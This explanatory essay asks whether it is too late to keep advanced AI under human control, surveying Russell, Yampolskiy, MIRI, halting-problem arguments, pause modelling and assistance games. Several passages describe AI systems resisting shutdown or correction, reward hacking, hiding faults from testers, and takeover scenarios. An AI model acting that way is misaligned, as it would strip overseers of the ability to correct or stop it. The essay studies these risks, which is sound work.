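# Is it already too late to keep advanced AI under human control?

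## What "too late" means for control of AI

The AI control problem is how people can stay safely in charge of AI systems more capable than themselves. Being in charge broadly means being able to correct, stop or replace a system. Nobody has a solution that would cover superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, yet the leading AI companies are working towards it. Some researchers have concluded that people will lose control of AI before anyone finds a solution, and that companies and governments will waste whatever time is left. Others think that better training methods, different designs, an agreed slowdown or some mix of these can still keep people in control.

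The phrase "too late" covers several different beliefs about controlling AI. Someone who thinks no one could ever control a superintelligence will want different policies from someone who thinks the research needs another ten years, and different evidence would change their minds.

### The control problem and its vocabulary

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out the problem in *If We Succeed* (2022). Intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species. People are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. Russell defines "power" as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. By that definition the task sounds close to contradictory, and he thinks the usual way of building AI makes failure almost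 inevitable.

In that usual way, which Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for chess, but in the real world nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly. A very capable machine will pursue the flawed version, if necessary by acting in advance to keep people from interfering. It needs neither consciousness nor malice to do this. Russell compares the situation to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always used to undo the first two.

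Russell's alternative is human-compatible AI, a phrase from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* for AI designed to serve human interests and accept human correction. Such a machine would pursue people's objectives while staying uncertain about what they are, which would give it a reason to defer to people. Russell models this with what he calls assistance games. Researchers use the word corrigibility for a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

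A more common word is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value. Russell now regrets having used it. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, covers an October 2026 interview in which he complained that the word makes people imagine a machine that knows exactly what they want, a goal he considers unattainable. If solving the control problem requires a perfect match with human values, the solution may never come. Building a machine that is partly wrong about what people want but stays correctable is an easier goal.

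Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, acquire their objectives through training, not from a line of code that someone could read and fix. Developers first train a base model to predict text. Its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. This is called reward hacking, and it is the closest thing in daily practice to Russell's genie. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can read it to look for bad intentions, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring.

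The companies' plans for controlling superintelligence resemble one another. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, discussed them with host Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (2026). Irving thinks the plans could work, but he also thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will.

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ considerably. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses methods from safety engineering, quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes any case in which people can no longer dependably steer, change or switch off a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition is narrower: systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". If a company spends an afternoon unable to stop one of its AI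 agents, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, it has lost control under the European definition but not under the report's.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of loss of control from AI, defence, aviation and nuclear safety and found none that a policymaker could readily use. It instead classifies losses by degree, and defines a "bounded" loss of control as one that can do great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that control exists at several levels, so people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. By that standard, small losses don't require anything like superintelligence and have been possible for a long time.

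Loss of control, without a qualifier, means the point after which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) says that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic "have already crossed the line". They may well have crossed some line, but the one that would make it "too late" is much further along.

### Russell's two transitions

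Russell gave his own account of the timing on a podcast with Nils Gilman in July 2026. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema, quotes it at length in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition", in which AI systems become capable enough to achieve whatever objectives they have, whether or not people share them. He does not think the transition will be sharp, but he says that after it "we no longer have a say in what happens".

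Russell describes an earlier transition, which he calls much harder to perceive, when the time left until loss of control becomes shorter than the time people need to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think that moment has already passed. In the same conversation, he says that if designers work out how to build safety in from the beginning, people might coexist with advanced AI systems indefinitely and even flourish.

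These statements are more compatible than they seem. Passing the earlier point means that, at the current pace, advanced AI will arrive before a solution for controlling it. That could still be reversed if somebody finds a much faster route to a solution, or if governments agree to slow the development of AI. The loss-of-control transition is permanent, because by definition people no longer have the means to reverse it.

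Gardels blurs the difference between a loss of control that has begun and one that is still ahead. In his headline, he writes that AI is already in the loss-of-control transition, and he paraphrases Russell as saying that AI has crossed the threshold. But in the passage he quotes, Russell speaks of what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens", which puts the transition in the future.

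Russell's phrase "most of the people I talk to" is hard to weigh because he gives no count or names, and people who talk to him about AI are presumably more worried than most. He also reports hearing from inside the companies that they do not know how to solve the problem and are hardly working on it, because a competitor would overtake them if they did. This is hearsay, though his unusually good access gives it some weight.

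The earlier point is hard to see because it depends on comparing two future lengths of time, and estimates of either can change greatly and quickly. In 2022, Russell wrote that he did not mean to imply general-purpose AI was close. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 guess that it would take "five to 500 years" and said it still held. Four years later, he was discussing whether time had already run out.

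### Earlier warnings

People have worried about losing control of AI since the field began. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He didn't say when this would happen or how long people would have to prevent it. He also offered no remedy in the lines that Russell and others now quote.

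Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, added the deadline in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The essay dealt with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because all of them might produce things that copy themselves. Joy expected the machines of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, enough for the intelligent robots that others were forecasting. He did not believe that people had "already gone too far down the path to alter course", but he wrote that nobody was trying yet and that the last chance to assert control, which he called the fail-safe point, was approaching fast. He wanted people to give up developing the most dangerous technologies and to give up some of the knowledge behind them.

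Joy also took seriously a slower way of losing control, which he was uncomfortable to find described by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. People hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until they depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off. The machines never rebel, and no single day marks when it became too late. A reply to Joy in *The Invisible Future* reduced his question to whether people can still change course or the direction is already beyond their control. That choice is too simple for Kaczynski's scenario, in which both could be partly true for a long time.

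The closest precursor to Russell's earlier transition is *The date of AI Takeover*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people planning their careers around AI risk should focus on the "point of no return", the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much, rather than the date of an AI takeover, which could come years later. In one of his scenarios, a developer is about to release an unaligned superhuman AI, nobody has a solution, and others are close to copying the system, so stopping one developer would achieve little. In another, narrower AI systems have become so embedded in the economy that money and politics prevent a change of course. In a third, which involves no dangerous machine, AI persuasion tools have split the public into camps so entrenched that nobody can discuss the risk seriously.

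Kokotajlo's point is easy to confuse with Russell's. Russell compares two durations, and that comparison can be unfavorable while people still have plenty of influence over both. Kokotajlo asks when people lose that influence. He evidently thinks they still have it, since in a 2026 Lawfare podcast he presents "AI 2040: Plan A", a policy path for delaying superintelligence.

### Four claims that people run together

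Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, holds that controlling superintelligence is impossible, whenever it is attempted. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared seeking such control to trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", one that never fails, however advanced the AI gets and whoever hacks it. He therefore rejects a pause and asks for a permanent ban. A proof that some buildable design stays correctable however capable it becomes would refute him. A mistake in the impossibility arguments would leave his claim unsupported, though it would not show that control is possible. Years of safe operation would be limited evidence against him, since he claims that no system can avoid failure forever. His view does not imply that it is already too late, because a ban would still work as long as nobody has built a superintelligence.

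A different claim is that control is possible but time is short. TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving* reports his view that alignment is solvable, but that progress is slow and developers may build extremely powerful AI before they learn to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone, is more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if such AI arrives this decade. The claim that time is short could prove wrong if AI progress stalls well below the dangerous level, or if safety researchers produce a method that demonstrably keeps working as models get stronger.

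Another claim is that people have time but will not use it. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells a joke Russell made about this in his 2019 book. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. This is a prediction about companies, governments and voters, so no discovery about machines can settle whether he is right. Only conduct can refute it, such as a developer holding back a profitable system, or states signing limits that inspectors can check and then keeping to them. Declarations of concern are weak evidence against it, since people can be very concerned and still not act.

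In its strongest sense, "too late" means that the outcome is already fixed and nothing anyone does now makes a difference. Very few people who have thought about the matter say this, even when their headlines seem to. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, but he also says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and calls for a pause now. A single available action that would appreciably change the odds is enough to refute the claim that everything is settled, though nobody can rerun history to check that the action worked.

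People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. A chart of fast AI progress is evidence about whether time is short, but neither it nor a government's failure to pass a law is evidence about whether control is impossible. The claims can also combine. If time is short and people will not use it, the result is much the same as if the outcome were fixed, except that people could still change the outcome by changing their minds. Irving does not expect researchers to settle the basic disputes until it is too late to change course. If he is right, anyone who waits to learn which claim is true has in effect chosen not to act.

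### The time margin

Russell's comparison is easier to handle as a single number, the time margin, which is the time until loss of control minus the time until somebody solves the control problem. If the margin is negative, the solution comes too late. The time to a solution should include the time the relevant developers take to adopt it, because a safe design protects nobody until it is used. Russell's 2022 essay is noticeably less hopeful about enforcing safe designs than about finding them.

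Nobody knows either time, so the useful quantity is the probability that the margin is positive. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the time to loss of control has a mean of 5 years and the time to a solution has a mean of 10. Suppose also that the two times are independent, so knowing one wouldn't help predict the other. Finally, suppose each follows an exponential distribution, which means the event has the same chance of happening in every short stretch of time, however long people have already waited.

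In any short period, then, loss of control is twice as likely as a solution, so the solution comes first one time in three. In general, the chance that the solution comes first is the mean time to loss of control divided by the sum of the two means, here 5/(5 + 10). The average margin is minus five years, so this imaginary world has passed Russell's earlier point on any natural reading, but it still gets the solution in time in a third of cases.

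| Illustrative case | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|
| Means of 5 years (loss of control) and 10 years (solution) | 0.33 |
| Mean time to loss of control doubles to 10 years | 0.50 |
| Mean time to solution halves to 5 years | 0.50 |
| Five-year pause, safety work at full speed | 0.60 |
| Five-year pause, safety work at half speed | 0.48 |
| Five-year pause, safety work at double speed | 0.75 |
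| AI doubles the speed towards loss of control only | 0.20 |
| AI doubles both speeds | 0.33 |

A pause is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development, alone or by agreement, so that safety work can keep up. In the example, a pause stops the loss-of-control clock for five years while the clock for finding a solution keeps running. The chance of finding a solution during those years is 1 − e^(−5/10), or about 0.39. If none is found, which has a probability of 0.61, the chance of success returns to the original one in three. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.39 plus a third of 0.61, or roughly 0.60.

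In this example, a five-year pause helps more than doubling the mean time to loss of control, even though each adds five years on average. Doubling gives most of the extra time to worlds that already had plenty, while a world with one year left gains only one more. A pause gives that world five more years. It is still no guarantee, and reaching a 90% chance would take a pause of about 19 years.

The weakest assumption in all this is that the search for a solution is independent of how fast loss of control approaches. The same AI progress that brings loss of control closer can also speed up the search, because AI systems can do both capabilities and safety research. If they do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round, the result is recursive self-improvement. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a second feedback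 loop, in which AI labour goes into making AI safe, and argues that this loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. He expects disaster if safety work cannot draw on AI labour to a comparable degree and nobody holds capabilities back, at least if the problem turns out to be fairly hard.

The last two rows of the table show how AI could change the odds. If it doubles both speeds, the odds stay at one in three, because only the ratio matters. If it doubles only the dangerous side's speed, they fall to one in five. Even when the odds stay the same, everything happens in half the calendar time, which is a problem because parliaments and treaty negotiators work no faster than before.

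Dependence also changes how much a pause helps. If stopping AI progress deprives safety researchers of better AI assistants, their work may go more slowly than it otherwise would, and a pause with safety research at half speed helps much less than one with it at full speed. If safety work stopped altogether, the pause would achieve nothing. A pause that begins once AI systems can double the speed of safety research does best, at 0.75. But that figure leaves out the risk of losing control during the wait, which in this example is about 18% in the first year alone.

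## Arguments that control is impossible or allows one attempt

Some of the most pessimistic conclusions about AI control are argued without data, from the meaning of "control", from theorems about computer programs, or from the fact that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. If control is impossible, the time to a solution is infinite and the time margin is negative however slowly AI advances. If people get only one attempt, the margin can still be positive, but they can't fail and try again, which is how engineering problems are usually solved.

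### Perfect control and adequate control

Yampolskiy's line about a perpetual safety machine is a slogan, but he attempts a proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can control simpler programs. A person can check a noughts-and-crosses program line by line, for example.

He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

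| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

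Further down the table, the car uses more of its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argues that neither end of the table gives people both safety and control, and that the two kinds in the middle only trade some of one for some of the other.

Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is a paradox. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", obeying means disobeying, and disobeying means failing to follow an order, so either way the AI is not under explicit control. Against delegated control, he considers a proposal by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy argues that such an AI would be controlled by people who are strangers to present humanity, and who might have concluded, for instance, that people should stop having children. He infers that no kind of control can provide both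 safety and control "with 100% certainty".

The paradox is valid but proves very little. It shows that no agent can carry out every order a person might give. A private can't carry out the order "Disobey!", but the sergeant who gives it is still in command. People who want to correct, stop and replace AI systems need a few particular orders to work, and an order to stop isn't paradoxical.

The argument about delegated control is stronger, but only against a machine that acts on an idealised version of human wishes and ignores what actual people tell it. Russell's assistance games are meant to produce a machine that takes account of what people say. Yampolskiy replies that a machine uncertain how to do its job can't be called safely controlled, but he is again demanding certainty.

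The argument therefore depends on the step from "not perfect" to "not good enough". Yampolskiy takes this step explicitly, writing that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks experts' arguments about AI risk into their premises, lays out his later version. He argues that guaranteeing safety forever would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance. He adds that a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees about the program don't cover them.

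The comparison with perpetual motion fails because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, while no known law rules out lasting safety. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, and over an unlimited time it is certain to fail. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that control never fails is about 98%. Safety can therefore last without the risk ever reaching zero, as long as the yearly risk falls fast enough. Yampolskiy doesn't expect this, because the system keeps learning and changing. He may be right, but his view is a prediction about machines and the people who look after them, not a consequence of any known law.

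In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that one way to prove stable goals impossible would be to show that an AI cannot modify itself with "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds". That standard is about right, and Yampolskiy's paradox falls far short of meeting it.

He also collects impossibility results from other fields, and several have the same gap. One, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be 100% efficient, because removing all error would cut off the information it runs on. A thermostat is this kind of regulator. It never holds a room at precisely 20 degrees, but it stays close enough for the people in it. A superintelligence's errors might matter much more, but that depends on how big they get.

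He also argues that a controller must be at least as intelligent as the thing it controls. People would then need a controlled super-superintelligence to control a superintelligence, and so on without end. But checking work is often easier than doing it. A fairly simple program can check a mathematical proof that its programmer could never have found. However, a plan to reorganise a power grid doesn't come with a proof, so people may be unable to check the things they most need to.

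Yampolskiy's conclusion is more moderate than his argument allows. He writes that researchers "can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", suggests relying on collections of narrow AI systems instead of a single general one, and describes a balance point at which a system could be very useful and carry only limited risk. None of this would seem worth doing if partial safety did not exist.

### What the halting problem rules out

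The most rigorous impossibility argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem asks for one procedure that can tell, for every program and every input, which it will be. Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists, and the usual proof is short:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that is always right about whether a program finishes.
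2. Write a second program, called Contrary, that reads the text of any program and asks the checker whether that program would finish if it were given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite. If the answer is "it finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary finishes at once.
3. Give Contrary its own text. Whatever the checker answers, Contrary makes the answer wrong, so the checker in step 1 cannot exist.

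*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author could prove the catalogue wrong by looking up the entry for her own book and doing the opposite of what it says.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because no checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. If such a checker existed, it could be used to find out whether any given program halts. One would write a new program that runs the original in isolation and then, if the original finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when the original finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which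 is impossible. To reach its conclusion about containment, the paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a checker that must give a yes or no for every possible program. A real checker can also answer "can't tell", and engineers can run only the programs it has cleared. The theorem implies that some programs will always get a "can't tell", but it does not imply that every useful AI must be among them.

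Melo and colleagues make much the same reply. No method can always determine whether an arbitrary finished AI is aligned, but developers can instead build an AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. Developers can then attach a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless stock answer. The combined system provably never produces an output that the judge rejects.

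This guarantee depends on how well the judge captures what people value, and the paper describes writing such a judge as the hard part. Testing every input in advance would not avoid this difficulty, because a message of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2<sup>320</sup> possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A second weakness matters more now that companies sell agents. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that putting a language model in a loop can destroy the guarantee. Each output may pass the judge, but the loop might never stop, and nobody has defined what would make the whole sequence acceptable. The paper's remedy is to force the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This works, but it limits the long tasks that make agents valuable.

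Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be restricted in that way. That may be true, but it is a judgement about which machines would be useful rather than a theorem. They also concede that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and people sensibly use their phones anyway. They write that computability theory cannot determine whether a superintelligence could have the same "practical safety".

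The paper's own example, the "busy beaver", supports both sides. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify these programs. When the paper came out, the record for programs with five internal states had stood since 1989, at 47,176,870 steps, and a proof still had to settle about 40 difficult programs. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished a computer-checked proof that no five-state program beats the 1989 record. So people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. But this case took 35 years, even though the programs are small enough to fit on an index card.

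Newer papers extend the argument to systems that change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that people can check a general AI as it is at one instant, but argues that no algorithm can certify in advance, for every such system, that a verified safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. The paper leaves open the empirical question of whether this limit would affect any actual system. People could instead check every new version before it runs, which seems manageable when a new version appears every few months, but much less so if recursive self-improvement produces one every hour.

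*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes bolder claims, including that the safety rules of the real world contain more information than any feasible neural network could store. It concludes that an AI system can never be "safety-critical" in the engineer's sense, so developers must either limit what AI can do or accept a risk they can't eliminate. But a machine doesn't need to store every rule if it can follow a shorter, more cautious one, such as leaving alone anything it has not been cleared to touch. This would make it less useful, as with the step limit. People also already accept some risk from aircraft and dams, so the dispute is over the amount of risk, which the theorems don't measure.

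*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. However, an unpredictable system may still be controllable. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's next ten moves, but anyone can predict that it will make only legal chess moves, and anyone can unplug it. A superintelligence might have reasons to stop people from unplugging it, but that worry comes from a different argument.

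### The argument from one attempt

Yudkowsky does not think control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for failing. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says that a textbook from 60 years in the future might contain a fairly simple solution. He worries that building AI safely could take two years longer than just building it, and that those two years might be enough to "destroy everything".

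MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues, in effect, that humanity has neither 200 years to learn to control AI nor the chance to fail and try again. Its three main premises are that AI won't stop at human level, that AI built with current methods will have the wrong goals, and that nobody can undo the mistake of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

MIRI supports the first premise by pointing out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding computing power to a machine is easier than evolving a larger skull. In Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. Few people who have thought about it still insist that human intelligence is a ceiling, and the more serious dispute is about how fast AI will move past it. Chess programs took decades to get from decent amateur to world champion level. If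 general AI stays near human level for even a few years, researchers can study it and use it for safety research before anything far more capable exists. MIRI expects the step to superintelligence to be quick, but the lack of a ceiling doesn't show that it will be.

MIRI argues that AI systems would end up with the wrong goals because developers grow them more than they design them. Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal goals can produce the same behaviour. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well only until junk food became available. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would also have reason to resist correction, because changing its goal would make the original one harder to achieve. MIRI's researchers expect that some way of building AI without these defects exists in principle, but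 they don't expect anyone to find it soon.

Yampolskiy also collects arguments from people who think this is too gloomy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. If alignment is not a clean problem, he suggested, it may be a long list of fairly easy tasks. The researcher Tobias Baumann put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the opinions of others. He reasoned that designers have complete freedom over how they build an AI, need only one approach to work, and have no one working against them.

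Christiano's point is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a solution as proof that none exists, but it is less reassuring about the problem itself. Even if early failure is poor evidence that a problem is hard, it doesn't suggest that the problem is easy, and ten years is too long if the deadline is five years away. Baumann's last reason assumes the point in dispute. If MIRI is right that a capable system would resist correction, such a system would be working against its designers. He also expected large resources to arrive once the problem became apparent, but that would help only if it became apparent in time.

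In 2008, Yudkowsky himself warned against giving up. He argued that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He said that "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated assumptions or "I can't see any way to do that", and that he used the word in the second sense. MIRI's pessimism about current methods is also a claim of the second kind, so it deserves considerable weight as expert opinion, but less than a theorem would. Yudkowsky's argument also counts against Yampolskiy, who wants those who think control is possible to carry the burden of proof. Nobody has proved that control is possible either, so the question remains open.

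The third premise makes this an argument about a single attempt. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Engineers normally get a new machine to work by watching it fail. MIRI argues that this approach won't work for dangerous AI, because a system too weak to take over is in a different situation from one that could. It compares testing the weaker system to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game, while the candidate knows who is watching. Good behaviour in the game reveals very little about what the candidate would do in office.

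The usual reply is that AI improves gradually, so people get many attempts before the critical one. Each new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and developers find and fix its faults while those faults are still survivable. Some system must still be the first that could take over if it tried, but practice on earlier models could prepare developers for it. A pilot's first solo flight usually goes well because the lessons were enough like the real thing.

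Gradual progress helps more when there are fewer faults and more of them show up early. Suppose a design has 20 independent faults, any of which would be fatal in a system powerful enough to take over. If each has a 90% chance of showing up in a weaker system, where developers can fix it, the chance of catching all 20 is only about 12%. At 99% each, it is 82%. With five faults at 90% each, it is 59%. Nobody knows how many faults a real design would have or how likely each is to show up early. The chance of catching them all is probably lower if the system is good at hiding its faults, and higher if solving one problem tends to solve others. The argument that developers get only one attempt is therefore much stronger if AI systems deceive their testers than if they don't.

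### "AI is easy to control"

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) was the most direct challenge to MIRI's second premise. They put the risk of extinction from AI at only about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes their main arguments at length and answers them in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Pope and Belrose compare training AI with raising children. Parents and teachers can't see inside a child's brain and have only examples, rewards and punishments to work with, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. AI developers have much better tools. They can read every number in a network and adjust them all directly through gradient descent, which nudges each number towards better performance. They also decide everything the system sees, and can run the same experiment thousands of times, resetting the system's memory in between. Pope and Belrose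 argue that if a model were secretly plotting murder, training would tend to dismantle the plot, because the circuits involved could instead be doing something that improves performance.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built more like a brain might behave, doubts the comparison with children. He thinks people are kind mostly because evolution gave them drives towards kindness, and that the effect of upbringing is overstated. He guesses that those drives would take a few hundred lines of code to write, but nobody knows what those lines are.

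He also distinguishes reading a network's numbers from understanding them. If a language model reliably answers "apple" where one might expect "banana", finding a satisfying reason could take decades. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to the essay, argues that access to the numbers is a reason for hope, but that the slow pace of research into what they mean undermines it. On the one-attempt problem, the post argues that developers can build theories and simulations of how an AI will behave once it sees real ways to subvert humanity, but they can test them only in reality, and first scientific theories don't have a great record. Pope replied that this critic had completely misunderstood what the essay meant by calling AI systems "white boxes".

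Byrnes's main objection is that Pope and Belrose assume future AI will be trained much like the language models of 2023. Several of their arguments would fail for a system that keeps learning while it works, as people do. Such a system would change with everything it read, so nobody could repeat an experiment on the same system. People can also harbour a secret wish for years without their brains overwriting it. Pope and Belrose can answer that their case requires only that developers can see and adjust a system's internals, whatever kind of system it is. But they would still lose much of the argument that relies on repeating experiments.

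Byrnes is less sure about language models themselves. He finds many of the optimistic and pessimistic arguments plausible for systems trained that way. Since 2023, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, so their models now differ somewhat from the ones the essay described. Researchers can test the essay's claim about hidden plots, which argument alone cannot settle.

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one participant suspects that the two sides have different kinds of AI in mind. This participant is very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than people, but worries about systems much smarter than the smartest human. Another thinks that optimism about the weaker models should make us considerably more optimistic about the stronger systems, since people could put the weaker models to good use. So the disagreement is partly about whether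 the weaker models will come first, and for long enough to help keep the stronger systems safe.

Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because someone might not use it. Some people want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, some trust safeguards that don't work, and a few would be content to see AI replace humanity. This argument is that people will waste their chance to control AI, not that control is impossible, so it would hold even if Pope and Belrose were entirely right on the technical question.

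### What argument alone can settle about timing

If the premises of the one-attempt argument hold, developers must already be using a solution before the first system that could take over is running. That leaves less time than people would assume if they expect to learn from a few disasters along the way. People must also trust the solution before its decisive test, and building that trust could take years after someone has found the right idea.

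The argument does not establish a timeline. In 2018, Yudkowsky used two extra years to illustrate how short a delay might be fatal, while MIRI's later essay suggests that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Neither figure follows from the premises. Both are informed guesses about research, and someone could accept every step of the argument and still guess ten years.

The other half of the margin, the time until advanced AI arrives, is no easier to deduce. In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky recalls that one of the Wright brothers thought powered flight was 50 years away two years before they flew, and that the physicist Enrico Fermi said much the same about a nuclear chain reaction two years before he produced one. He concludes that advanced AI could be two years off or 50, and that a sense that it is far away is very weak evidence, even from the people closest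 to the work. Both examples are of technologies that arrived early, and people don't collect examples of 50-year forecasts that were right. Even so, they show that not yet knowing how to build advanced AI is a poor reason to relax.

The two arguments also have different implications for delay. If Yampolskiy is right, a temporary pause would be useless. If MIRI is right, a long enough pause could save everyone, because researchers would use it to look for a solution that probably exists. Christiano thought even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an AI they can't align, and a convincing proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to.

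## Mathematical models of machines that accept correction

The impossibility arguments don't rule out a machine that people could reliably correct. Some researchers have looked for one using small mathematical models, where they can calculate when a capable machine does best by letting people overrule it. In these models, words like "believes" and "prefers" describe calculations, not feelings.

Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. He was responding to the common assumption that people could always switch off a misbehaving machine.

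### Three principles and the assistance game

Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* rests on three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them comes from human behaviour. Russell's definition of behaviour includes commands, requests, inaction and even the things and institutions people have made.

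In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned these ideas into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot play together and get the same score, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates the probabilities as it watches what she does. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own, so if she drinks coffee every morning, it should learn to make her coffee rather than to want some itself.

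In the paper's example, the human and the robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each kind. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot might then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, her own turn is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. So she benefits from teaching the robot and it benefits from learning, though nobody programmed either of them to do so.

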